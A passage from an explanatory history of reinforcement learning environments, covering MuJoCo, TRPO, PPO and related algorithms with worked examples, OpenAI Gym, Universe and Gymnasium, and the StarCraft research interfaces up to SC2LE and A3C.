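MuJoCo also had errors, and the release notes on its archived website list several that the developers fixed in October 2018. Constraints that weld two moving bodies together had behaved unphysically because of a mistake in their derivation, and part of the ball joint calculation had been wrong. By then researchers had been publishing learning results on MuJoCo for more than three years, although many of the standard bodies use only hinges and sliding joints, not ball joints.

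### Learning to swim, hop and walk

DQN compares the estimated values of all available actions, which is easy with 18 joystick actions. A motor can apply any torque within a range, so there are infinitely many actions to compare. Policy gradient methods avoid the comparison by training the policy directly. The network outputs an average torque for each joint, the program adds random variation, and training makes the variations that worked better than expected more likely. The amount by which an action beats expectations is its advantage, written Â. The program adjusts the network in the direction

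average of ∇ log π(a | s) × Â,

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the network's weights that most increases the probability of action a.

Choosing how far to go in that direction is difficult. If a single training step changes a walking agent's policy too much, the agent may start falling over immediately and then have only data about falling to learn from.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced the algorithm TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. At each update, TRPO looks for the policy that most improves the expected advantage without differing from the old policy by more than a fixed amount. They measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and allowed an average of up to 0.01.

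"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, TRPO, in MuJoCo on a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, all confined to a plane. The reward was forward speed minus a tiny penalty for effort. The hopper also earned 1 point for each time step it stayed up, and its episode ended when it fell. TRPO learned to move all three forward from scratch, with no built-in notion of balance or stepping.

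The natural policy gradient, an algorithm published in 2002, ran on the same bodies in the same engine. It differs from TRPO mainly by using a fixed penalty on policy changes instead of a fixed limit. It did well on the swimmer but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even though the researchers tried a range of step sizes and reported the best. This is only one comparison, made by TRPO's inventors, but it is unusually direct evidence that a usable environment wasn't enough. The engine had been running in Todorov's laboratory for about five years by then.

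TRPO also learned to play the seven Atari games from the 2013 DQN paper, taking about 30 hours per game on a 16-core computer. A version called vine scored 7,733 in Q\*bert, against DQN's 1,952, but only 34 in Breakout, against DQN's 168. Vine tries several actions from the same state, so it works only if the environment can be returned to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

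In the same year John Schulman and others at Berkeley introduced generalized advantage estimation, a better way to calculate Â. A second network learns V(s), the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s. After each step the program computes how much better things went than V predicted:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The advantage adds up these surprises, giving less weight to later ones:

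Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the estimate depends heavily on V, which may be wrong. Raising λ to 1 makes it depend on the rewards that followed, many of which had little to do with the action. Typical settings are γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a prediction error ten steps later counts 54 percent as much as an immediate one.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) at DeepMind took another approach in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, adapting DQN into an algorithm called DDPG. DDPG keeps DQN's network for estimating action values and adds a second network that outputs a single action. Training shifts the second network toward actions with higher estimated values, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through all possible torques. Using the same settings for every task, DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including manipulation and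 legged locomotion.

Both groups had close ties to MuJoCo's developers. The TRPO paper thanks Todorov and Yuval Tassa for providing the simulator, and Tassa and Tom Erez are coauthors of the DDPG paper.

### PPO step by step

TRPO requires a complicated calculation to keep each update within its limit. In 2017 OpenAI replaced that calculation with a few lines of code. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, called the result PPO. It compares the new policy with the old one through a ratio for each action in the data:

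ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

A ratio of 1.1 means that the new policy is 10 percent more likely to take that action. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

If an action has an advantage of +2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases the term from 2 to 2.4. At ρ = 1.5, the first expression is 3 but the second is still 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller one. Making the action even more likely doesn't increase the term, so training stops raising its probability.

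With an advantage of −2, training lowers ρ, and the term improves from −2 at ρ = 1 to −1.6 at ρ = 0.8. It stays at −1.6 below that, so lowering ρ further brings no gain. If updates based on other data have raised ρ to 1.5 for this bad action, the two expressions are −3 and −2.4. The term takes the smaller value, −3, so clipping does not weaken the gradient that lowers ρ.

The whole algorithm repeats four steps:

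1. One or more copies of the environment run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, 2,048 in the MuJoCo experiments.
2. The program computes the advantage of every action taken.
3. It goes through this data ten times in small random batches of 64, adjusting the network to increase the clipped objective.
4. The adjusted policy becomes the old policy, and the program discards the data.

Step 3 reduces the amount of experience PPO needs. A plain policy gradient method uses each batch for only one update, because repeated updates on the same data often make the policy much worse. The steps must run in order, but the copies in step 1 can run in parallel.

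To check that clipping was responsible, Schulman and colleagues trained variants on seven MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments with a common interface. Each run lasted a million steps, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| No limit on change | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
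| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best fixed penalty on KL divergence | 0.72 |
| Best self-adjusting penalty on KL divergence | 0.74 |

Without any limit, the average score was worse than random play, mainly because of half-cheetah, a task in which a two-legged body learns to run. PPO also beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all the tasks. Its results on Atari were more mixed. PPO had the best average over the whole of training in 30 of 49 games, but the rival algorithm ACER was ahead at the end of training in 28.

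Simulating the physics took little time in experiments of this size. In 2015, MuJoCo could simulate a humanoid at 14,500 steps per second. At that speed, a million physics steps take just over a minute, and a million actions lasting five physics steps each take about six minutes. PPO would not have arrived much earlier with a faster engine.

PPO's simplicity made it easy to use elsewhere. OpenAI used it to train its Dota 2 agents, and researchers later applied it to language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for an alternative to PPO's clipping.

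### New terrain for the same engine

The early tasks took place on flat ground, and their rewards had to be designed carefully because small changes could produce strange gaits. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind kept the reward simple and varied the terrain instead. They trained a two-legged walker that moved in two dimensions, a four-legged body and a humanoid with 21 powered joints on obstacle courses in MuJoCo. A program generated a new course for each episode from hurdles, gaps, slopes, walls and raised platforms.

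The reward was mostly for forward speed, with small terms for effort and posture and none for jumping or crouching. The walker still learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. Progress was faster when obstacles became gradually harder along the course. The agents saw the height of the ground ahead, and processing that information in a separate part of the network sped up learning considerably.

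The algorithm was a version of PPO that spread the work over many machines and used the self-adjusting penalty instead of clipping. It performed about as well as TRPO but finished sooner as the researchers added workers. The team changed both the algorithm and the environment, so the experiment can't fully separate their contributions. It does show that researchers could get new behavior from an engine published five years earlier by writing a better task layer. In 2018 DeepMind released a standard set of such tasks, described in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), and designed them to have a uniform structure and rewards that are easy to interpret.

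### What the license cost

Todorov's company, Roboti, released MuJoCo Pro 1.0 on July 20, 2015, five months after the TRPO paper. A comparison by Legged Robotics, which developed a competing engine, dates MuJoCo's initial release to 2015, although Todorov's laboratory had used it since about 2010. From September 2015, the software required an activation key. In spring 2016, Roboti introduced a free 30-day trial for individuals, tied to one computer. A license cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, according to Freethink's *DeepMind's pricey robot simulator is now available for free*.

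Many Gym users complained about this to OpenAI, which released a free alternative called Roboschool in 2017. It runs on Bullet and has twelve environments, eight of which replace MuJoCo tasks. While porting these tasks, the developers retuned the walker to move more slowly, made the four-legged ant heavier and gave the humanoid a more realistic energy penalty, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

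Roboschool also added harder tasks. Policies trained on the older walking tasks often repeated one cycle of movements and fell after a small push. In a new task, the humanoid had to chase a moving flag while cubes hit it, and get up when it fell. PPO learned this task with up to 128 copies of the environment running at once.

Other researchers made their own replacements for MuJoCo. One group substituted the open-source engine DART in a copy of Gym and found that policies could transfer between the two engines. *Terrain RL Simulator* (2018) also runs on Bullet and contrasts it with MuJoCo, which was neither free nor open. PyBullet, a Python package for Bullet, was another free option.

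This duplicated work and divided the results among benchmarks that were similar but not equivalent. There is little sign that the license delayed the landmark results, since the TRPO, DDPG and PPO papers all used MuJoCo. It mainly held back people without access, and it is hard to know how much they would have achieved otherwise.

DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and immediately made it free to download. The source code took longer to prepare, and *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022) announced its release on May 23, 2022. A project record at Ecosyste.ms now lists 87 contributors to the code, which a three-person team started. OpenAI has stopped supporting Roboschool.

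### Moving the physics to graphics chips

MuJoCo is fast, but the software used to control it can slow simulations down. Most researchers control it from Python, which normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time. OpenAI's *Faster physics in Python* (2017) announced a library that handled parallel simulations more efficiently, but in 2022 Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool still listed the problem among those to solve.

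Developers have since rebuilt simulators to run on GPUs, which can simulate thousands of copies of a body at once on the same chip as the network that controls them. Examples include Isaac Gym, Brax, and versions of MuJoCo written in JAX and Warp, two systems for programming GPUs. MuJoCo Playground provides a set of training tasks for this kind of simulation. A single body isn't necessarily simulated faster, but PPO can collect its batch from thousands of bodies in the time one body would need for a few steps.

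Contact is again difficult to handle, because GPUs work best when every copy of the simulation performs the same operations. One simulated robot may be in the air while another lies on the floor with a dozen contacts, so the number of forces to solve for differs between copies and changes from step to step.

Other simulators also use MuJoCo's treatment of contact. Newton, a newer physics engine, can use MuJoCo as its solver, and Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes solving all contacts together with soft constraints "the way MuJoCo does". These simulators can also inherit MuJoCo's limitations. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, MuJoCo handles collisions only between convex shapes, so the software wraps any other shape in a convex hull. A mug simulated this way would have no opening for a finger or a spoon unless someone built it from several pieces.

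*Survey on Simulators for Robot Learning* reports that researchers now have so many engines, frameworks and benchmarks that choosing among them has become difficult. Faster simulation also doesn't guarantee that a policy will work on a real robot. The simulated masses, friction and motors always differ somewhat from the real ones, and an agent can come to depend on the simulated values. Researchers often vary those values during training so that the agent is less likely to depend on any one setting. Heess and colleagues similarly found that agents trained on more varied terrain could be more robust. Running thousands of bodies at once makes that variety much easier to produce, but someone still has to measure the robot and decide what to vary.

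## OpenAI Gym and Universe: one interface for many environments

By 2015, researchers could train agents on Atari games and on bodies simulated in MuJoCo, but the two had separate interfaces. Anyone who wanted to run one algorithm on both, as in "Trust Region Policy Optimization", had to connect it to each separately. OpenAI released Gym in April 2016 so that the same code could run on either. In December it released Universe, an attempt to turn almost any computer program into an environment. Gym became the field's standard interface, but OpenAI gave up on Universe within a year and a half.

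### Earlier common interfaces

Researchers had long wanted a shared interface. *RL-Glue* (Tanner and White, 2009) traces its interface to a 1996 project by Richard Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria. The paper describes a field in which people wrote agents and environments in incompatible frameworks. Repeating someone else's experiment could take a long time and was sometimes impossible, because an article has no room to specify an environment in full.

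RL-Glue divides an experiment into four programs. The agent program chooses actions and learns, and the environment program computes observations and rewards. The experiment program controls what runs, and the RL-Glue program carries messages between the agent and the environment. These messages travel over network connections, so an agent written in Java can learn in an environment written in C++. The connections add a small delay to every step, so Tanner and White also offered a faster mode that links everything into a single program, but only for experiments written entirely in Java or entirely in C and C++.

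Tanner and White name five other projects with aims that overlap RL-Glue's. They also mention ongoing work to connect an Atari emulator to RL-Glue. Tanner and White were both at the University of Alberta, where Naddaf was building ALE at about that time.

Berkeley researchers released a later collection, rllab, shortly before Gym. It covered continuous control, meaning tasks such as walking in which the agent sets motor torques. It never became much of a rival to Gym, and OpenAI included some of its tasks in Gym and said in the launch announcement that the Berkeley researchers would join the company that summer.

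### How Gym works

OpenAI first wrote Gym to speed up its own research. According to the announcement, it released Gym because existing collections of environments had too little variety and were often hard to install, and because published papers used slightly different versions of the same task. A small change to the reward or the set of actions can make a task much easier or harder.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) reduces the interface to two main functions. The first, `reset`, starts an episode and returns the first observation. The second, `step`, takes an action and advances the environment by one time step. It returns the new observation, the reward, a `done` flag that is true if the episode has ended, and debugging information.

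Each environment also has an observation space and an action space, which define the observations it can return and the actions it accepts. The 18 joystick actions of an Atari game form a Discrete space, whose members are single integers. Motor torques form a Box space, whose members are arrays of numbers within a range. A learning program can read these definitions and give its network the right number of inputs and outputs.

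If somebody had packaged the Burning Forest example for Gym, an agent could learn in it with ten lines of code:

```
env = make("BurningForest-v0")
obs = env.reset()
done = False
total = 0
while not done:
    action = agent.act(obs)
    new_obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
    agent.learn(obs, action, reward, new_obs, done)
    obs = new_obs
    total = total + reward
```

The 16 tiles are numbered from 0 to 15, row by row. In this example, tile 1 has vegetation and tile 5, just below it, is on fire. The observation is the fire engine's tile number and whether the engine has visited the water. `reset` returns (0, no).

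1. The agent chooses "right". `step` moves the fire engine to tile 1 and returns the observation (1, no), a reward of −0.1 and `done` = false. The agent learns from this transition, and the total is −0.1.
2. The agent chooses "down". `step` moves the fire engine to tile 5 and returns (5, no), a reward of −1 and `done` = true. The agent learns that this was a bad move, the total falls to −1.1, and the loop stops.

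To switch to Seaquest, the programmer changes the name in the first line. The rest stays the same, provided the agent can handle Atari screens and 18 actions.

Gym does not specify an interface for the agent, so `agent.act` and `agent.learn` are just names a programmer might choose. Brockman and colleagues left this open because algorithms learn at different times. The agent in the loop above learns after every step, while an algorithm like PPO collects thousands of steps before learning from them as a batch. RL-Glue, by contrast, required the agent to be a program that followed a set protocol.

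Every environment's name ends in a version number. If a change affects how CartPole-v0 behaves, the new version is named CartPole-v1, so that nobody accidentally compares scores from two different tasks.

OpenAI also set up a website with a scoreboard for each environment. Gym's environments were public, so anyone could tune a program to them, whereas an image-recognition contest can keep its test pictures secret. To avoid a pure competition for the highest score, OpenAI asked users to submit a description of their method with a link to the code, so that others could judge whether it would work elsewhere. Brockman and colleagues also wanted researchers to report how much practice an agent needed, since a laboratory with enough computers can raise the final score by training longer.

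### What Gym changed

OpenAI launched Gym 28 months after the first DQN paper and 14 months after the TRPO paper. Brockman and colleagues cite both algorithms among the recent advances that made better benchmarks necessary. Most of the demanding environments in the first release ran on existing engines. The Atari games used ALE, the robots used MuJoCo, and the Go opponent was a free program called Pachi.

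"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" came out after Gym and tested PPO on Gym's versions of the MuJoCo tasks. PPO could have been tested without Gym, with some extra programming, since researchers had used TRPO to train similar simulated bodies in MuJoCo two years earlier.

Sharing an interface probably saved the field as a whole even more work. Connecting ten algorithms to fifty environments takes 500 pieces of code without a common interface but 60 with one, because each algorithm and each environment then needs only a single connection. A student could also install a set of working environments and start on the algorithm the same day, although the MuJoCo tasks still required a license.

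Evidence for Gym's influence usually comes from counts published by its later maintainer, the Farama Foundation (2022). By October 2022, Gym had been installed 43 million times, more than 32,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used it, and over 4,500 papers had cited it. The installation count is the weakest evidence, because one project's automated tests can install the same package thousands of times.

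Towers and colleagues list five widely used training libraries, including Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, that work with Gymnasium, Gym's successor. The developers of free replacements for MuJoCo also kept Gym's interface, although they didn't have to, probably because their users already had code written for it. Not everyone adopted the interface, however, and DeepMind published its own, dm_env.

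None of this shows how much faster research went, and no independent study seems to have measured it. RL-Glue, a rough comparison, had a similar purpose and similar arguments behind it seven years earlier, but no boom followed. Gym came out after DQN and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had already drawn many people to the field, and it included a large set of environments in Python. Gym may have benefited from the growth of deep reinforcement learning as much as it contributed to it. Gym also made results comparable only in part, because popular libraries still differ, as Castro found, on whether losing a life in an Atari game ends the episode.

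### Universe

OpenAI built Universe to avoid writing a new interface for every game. The agent used a remote desktop, software that lets people control a distant computer. It received the pixels of a 1,024 by 768 screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements. Universe could use any program that a person could operate this way as an environment, without access to the program's source code or memory.

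OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a release of a thousand environments. Most were Flash games, small games that ran in a web browser. The release also included Atari games and 80 small web tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. Game companies including EA and Valve had given permission for more games. The announcement also names Grand Theft Auto V, but OpenAI's notes to the code list that game among the integrations left out of the release.

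The task layer still took work. Naddaf had found each Atari score in the console's memory, but Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for that. OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen, because ordinary text-recognition software struggled with unusual fonts and moving backgrounds. Other code clicked through the menus at the start of each game. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function, so a reinforcement learning agent had no reward to learn from in the other 900.

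The Universe announcement credits 31 people, compared with seven authors on the Gym paper. Some of the 31 negotiated with game companies, which had hardly been necessary for Gym. Clark (2016), an OpenAI employee who worked on the launch, took the time spent on Universe as a sign that environments and computing power were becoming strategically more important than fixed datasets, as he wrote in his newsletter *Import AI*.

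### The cost of real time

A Gym environment pauses after each call to `step`, so the agent can take a millisecond or an hour to choose its next action. A Universe game kept running while the agent chose, so OpenAI warned users that their agents could not take "thinking breaks".

This made experience slow to collect. OpenAI ran many copies at once, but it would have needed more than 800 remote desktops, each running at 60 frames a second, to match the rate Ape-X later reached with 360 Atari emulators.

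The remote desktop also added a delay. Over the public internet, a picture took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 to choose an action, and the action took 30 to have an effect. A game running at 60 frames a second advances nine frames in those roughly 150 milliseconds. An algorithm that stores each action with the screen that prompted it, as DQN does, therefore learns about a situation that was already out of date when the action arrived. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) points out that larger networks make this problem worse because they take longer to choose an action.

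On a single machine the delay was only 40 milliseconds, or two to three frames, but it varied from moment to moment. Two laboratories could therefore run the same code and the same version of a game and still give their agents different tasks. Gym's version numbers did not reflect these differences, which came from the network and the hardware.

### What came of Universe

Agents could still learn in real time. OpenAI's example agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 out of a possible +21. People who tried the same version scored only −11, because it ran at four times normal speed. Agents also learned several racing games. On some of the web tasks, agents had trouble finding any reward by trial and error, and OpenAI got results by first training them to imitate recordings of people.

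*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) turned the web tasks into a separate research platform. The Decoder quotes its conclusion that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". No result on the games became as well known as DQN.

When OpenAI launched Universe, it promised a benchmark for transfer learning "in upcoming weeks", to measure whether practice on some games helps an agent with others. It also promised tools for adding new environments and a collection of human demonstrations. The last entry in Universe's changelog dates from February 2017. The transfer benchmark appeared 16 months after the launch, on a different platform, Gym Retro. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), that it had not been able to get good results from Universe. It blamed environments that did not wait for the agent, could run only in real time and were often unreliable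 because they read the state of the game off the screen.

Gym Retro went back to Naddaf's method. It runs old console games in emulators that advance only when the agent acts, and a small file for each game records where the score is stored in memory. The first release had 30 games for the Sega Genesis console and 62 for the Atari. A month later Pfau, Nichol and colleagues announced a full release with over 1,000 games, about as many environments as Universe had offered.

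Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, used the Gym interface to test agents on 11 levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. An agent earned up to 9,000 points for moving right to the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Each agent had a million time steps per test level, about 18 hours of play, and some had first trained on other levels. For comparison, human players had two hours of practice on other levels and one hour on each test level.

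| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK, a script that ignores the screen | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, with practice on other levels | 2,969 |
| PPO, with practice on other levels | 3,128 |
| Humans | 7,438 |

Practice on other levels doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned transferred. Without that practice, PPO scored lower than JERK, which tries sequences of buttons and increasingly repeats the ones that scored well. Even the best agent got less than half the human score. OpenAI had fixed the three faults it found in Universe, but the algorithms of the time still could not do what it had hoped Universe would make possible.

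Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks, called the project "way too early" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random on a web page almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Karpathy thinks such agents needed a language model first, because it already represents what the words on a page mean. This is one participant's judgment in hindsight, but it fits OpenAI's difficulties with the web tasks in 2016. If Karpathy is right, a faster Universe would not have produced a capable web agent in 2017.

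### Who keeps a shared environment running

Gym had a different problem, because its environments needed upkeep. A folder of labeled pictures stays usable for decades, but an environment is a program that can stop working when the operating system, processor or Python changes. OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the first release. By late 2020 nobody was maintaining it, and it often failed to install correctly.

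In early 2021 OpenAI handed control of Gym's code to the developers of PettingZoo, a similar library for environments with several agents. Thirteen people had spent a year on PettingZoo, which included creating or standardizing about 60 environments. Their group became a nonprofit, the Farama Foundation. In October 2022 it released Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that it would maintain. Most users had to change only one line of their programs to switch. Volunteers had done all the work up to that point, and the foundation was looking for donations to pay its main developers.

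The maintainers also corrected a fault in the interface. Gym's `done` flag did not distinguish between an episode ended by something in the task, such as a fall or a finished race, and one that ran out of time but could otherwise have continued. Gymnasium has a separate flag for each, termination for the first and truncation for the second.

The distinction affects what an agent learns, because DQN's target leaves out the value of the next state when an episode ends. This is correct after a fall, because no more rewards can follow, but wrong after a time limit.

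Suppose a simulated body earns 1 point for every step it stays upright and has learned never to fall. With γ = 0.99, its future rewards are worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. If a time limit stops the episode and the program treats this as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. The body looks the same at step 200 as at step 50, so the network has to give both the same value, v. With a limit of 200 steps, one target in 200 is wrong, and the estimate settles where

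v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v.

The solution is about 67, which is a third too low. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it is about 91. If termination and truncation have separate flags, the program can use the reward alone after termination and add the estimated value of the next state after truncation.

Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in Towers and colleagues' example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line counts as termination, the agent can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, because nothing after the line matters. If it counts as truncation, the agent has a reason to slow down and drive as though the race continued. Whoever writes the task layer has to choose between the two.

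Gymnasium's `step` therefore returns five values instead of four, so older programs need a small change to run with it. The developers released version 1.0 in October 2024, and Towers and colleagues presented the library at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Gym no longer gets updates or bug fixes. On its website, the Farama Foundation now reports about 420 million installations across all its tools and 834 contributors. A core team of 12 people leads the work.

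## StarCraft: from reverse-engineered access to an official interface

With Universe, OpenAI tried to turn other companies' games into environments using little more than the screen. Researchers had faced a similar lack of access for much longer with StarCraft, a strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. They first wrote their own game, then adapted an open-source clone of another Blizzard game, and in 2009 began controlling StarCraft itself by altering the running program. Blizzard released an official interface in August 2017, but only for the sequel, StarCraft II. Sixteen months later, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar used it to beat professional players.

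In the usual form of both games, two players fight over a map in real time. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), sends workers to gather minerals and gas, and spends these on buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they must send scouts. A choice made in the first minutes may bring no benefit until the armies meet much later.

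### Free engines without expert players

In 2002, Michael Buro's group at the University of Alberta began writing a free game engine called Open Real-Time Strategy (ORTS). Commercial strategy games usually had no programming interface (Buro and Churchill, 2012, *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*), so researchers could not easily connect their programs. In ORTS, a central server simulated the game and sent each player only what that player's units could see. In commercial games of the time, every player's computer held the complete game state and hid part of it from the player, so a modified program could reveal the whole map.

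The first version of ORTS came out in 2004, according to a history of the field on the website Game Developer. It could run without graphics, which let programs train on thousands of games. About a year later, Buro and Furtak reported in *On the Development of a Free RTS Game Engine* that all the major components worked, but ORTS still could not save a game, and research on programs to play it had only just begun. The group had thus spent about three years reaching the point where Naddaf started with Stella. The group held yearly competitions from 2006 to 2009, but ORTS had no expert human players, so researchers could compare the programs only with one another.

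Others used Wargus, a clone of Blizzard's Warcraft II that runs on an open-source engine. In *Stratagus*, Ponsen, Lee-Urban and colleagues describe a fast-forward mode that shortened a typical battle from as much as 30 minutes to less than three. The mode did not work in network games, because the computers had to stay synchronized. Through their interface, a program could order a particular force to attack, but the engine chose the targets and paths.

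According to Game Developer, Wargus lacked replays to analyze, an active player base, and good networking for matches between programs. Ponsen and colleagues note that Wargus could record and replay games, so what was missing was probably a large collection of games by good players. Researchers mostly tested their programs against a few scripted opponents and could not compare results, and the work eventually stagnated. Both engines were open and could run fast, but a research group could not create a community of skilled players the way it could write an engine.

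### Taking control of a running program

StarCraft had such a community, including professionals in South Korea. In 2009 the Brood War API (BWAPI), named after StarCraft's expansion pack, gave programs access to the game. Churchill explains in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that its developers reverse-engineered the game, meaning they worked out from the finished program how it stores its data. BWAPI inserts its own code into the running game, reads the state of the units from memory and writes commands back. Naddaf had also searched a game's memory by hand, but that memory was only 128 bytes and the emulator was open source.

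Michael Mateas of the University of California, Santa Cruz, recommended BWAPI on a mailing list in 2010. In *Open source RTS engine recommendations?*, Mateas (2010) wrote that StarCraft was not free but was cheap, and that it had many expert players to compare programs with and large numbers of recorded games to learn from.

BWAPI was much less suited to running games in bulk. Ben Weber, also at Santa Cruz, organized the first StarCraft competition for programs, or bots, in 2010. He started every game by hand on two laptops and ran about 60. In 2011 Churchill and a student, Jason Lorenz, spent several months of the summer writing software that scheduled and ran games on a network of computers. Each pair of the 13 bots then played 30 games, for a total of 2,340. That was enough for a fair tournament, but deep reinforcement learning can need millions of games.

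BWAPI also let bots do things that Blizzard never intended, such as sliding buildings across the map or walking ground units over walls. The organizers had to ban these tricks.

Most bots combined hand-written rules with some search. They were good at particular skills but bad at adapting. After the 2011 competition the winner, Skynet, played Oriol Vinyals, a former StarCraft professional who later led the AlphaStar project. Vinyals won easily by changing strategy in the middle of the game.

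In 2014 a programmer got a bot to play StarCraft II by intercepting the commands the game sent to the graphics system, but the bot had access only to what was on the screen. Facebook's AI researchers began using the original StarCraft for reinforcement learning in 2016. They published work on micromanagement, the control of individual units in combat, which is only one part of the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) wrote in *StarCraft II* that they knew of no attempt to solve the full game with reinforcement learning from start to finish, although BWAPI had been available for eight years.

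### What only Blizzard could supply

Vinyals (2016) announced the collaboration between DeepMind and Blizzard on November 4, 2016, in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*. On the same day, Blizzard's *BlizzCon Recap* mentioned an interface that the company was considering for the first quarter of 2017. The interface was released on August 9, 2017, more than four months after that quarter ended. Development took longer than the nine months between announcement and release, because the partners already had a working design to show in November. The 2017 paper lists 25 authors, seven of whom worked at Blizzard, which gives an idea of the team's size but not of how much time its members spent on the project.

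The release had four parts that outsiders could not easily have made:

- **A headless Linux build.** The retail game runs on Windows and Mac, while research clusters mostly run Linux. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* describes a standalone version designed to run in the cloud.
- **The programming interface.** A program can start a game, read its state, send actions and step through replays, without anyone tampering with the game's memory. In training, the game can wait for the agent, which Universe's games could not do.
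- **Feature layers.** These are image-like grids that the game engine produces from its own data.
- **Anonymized replays.** Blizzard recorded ranked games on Battle.net, its online service, whereas the original StarCraft had no central collection. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, put the number at 65,000 on release and promised more than half a million within weeks.

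DeepMind added a set of small practice tasks and PySC2, a Python library that wraps Blizzard's interface for use by learning programs. The whole package is called SC2LE, the StarCraft II Learning Environment.

### How an agent sees and plays StarCraft II

Each pixel in a feature layer gives one fact about a spot on the map, such as the height of the ground or the type, owner or health of the unit there. One set of layers covers the part of the map on the player's screen in detail, and a coarser set covers the whole map. DeepMind's researchers played the game from these layers themselves and found that 64 by 64 pixels was enough to pick out small units.

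An action consists of a function and its arguments. To select all the units in a rectangle and add them to the current selection, the agent sends

`select_rect(select_add, (x1, y1), (x2, y2))`

where the two points are opposite corners. A human does this by dragging the mouse. There are about 300 functions with 13 types of argument, and the environment tells the agent which functions are available at the moment. DeepMind counts roughly 100 million possible actions on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. Rectangles account for nearly all of them: each corner can be any of 7,056 points, and the first argument has two values, so there are 2 × 7,056² ≈ 99.6 million combinations.

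SC2LE also has a raw interface, which is closer to BWAPI. It lists every visible unit with its properties, regardless of where the camera is pointing, and lets the agent command units by number without selecting them first. Vinyals and colleagues considered using it cheating in comparisons with humans, and did not use it for their first agents.

The task layer offers two rewards. The first, given at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second is the change in Blizzard's score, which counts a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. This second reward gives the agent feedback throughout the game but is only loosely related to winning.

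StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps a second at its "faster" speed setting. On a full-size map, one copy of the environment ran at 200 to 700 steps per second, or 9 to 31 times real time, compared with 100 times for the Atari emulator. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) report in *AlphaStar Unplugged* that the average two-player game takes about 15,000 steps, so one copy needs 21 to 75 seconds per game. Most of the computation on large maps went into simulating the game, so leaving out more of the picture saved little time, but running many copies in parallel worked well.

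### A3C and the first results

The first agents learned with A3C, short for Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic, which DeepMind had published in 2016. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a value estimate V(s) like the one in generalized advantage estimation. Many copies of the environment run at once. Each copy plays up to n steps and then calculates a return:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ V(s_{t+n}).

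The first terms are rewards the agent received, and the last is the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. The advantage is Â_t = G_t − V(s_t). A3C uses it to adjust the policy, as the policy gradient methods used on MuJoCo do. It also moves V(s_t) toward G_t and gives the policy a small bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 5 points, the next three rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the estimate afterward is again 5. With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.99 + 0.97 × 5 ≈ 5.84. The return exceeds the first estimate by 0.84, which is the advantage, so the program makes the action more likely and raises that estimate.

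"Asynchronous" means that each copy updates the shared network as soon as it finishes its steps, without waiting for the others. Because the copies are in different situations, their data is varied enough that A3C doesn't need DQN's replay memory.

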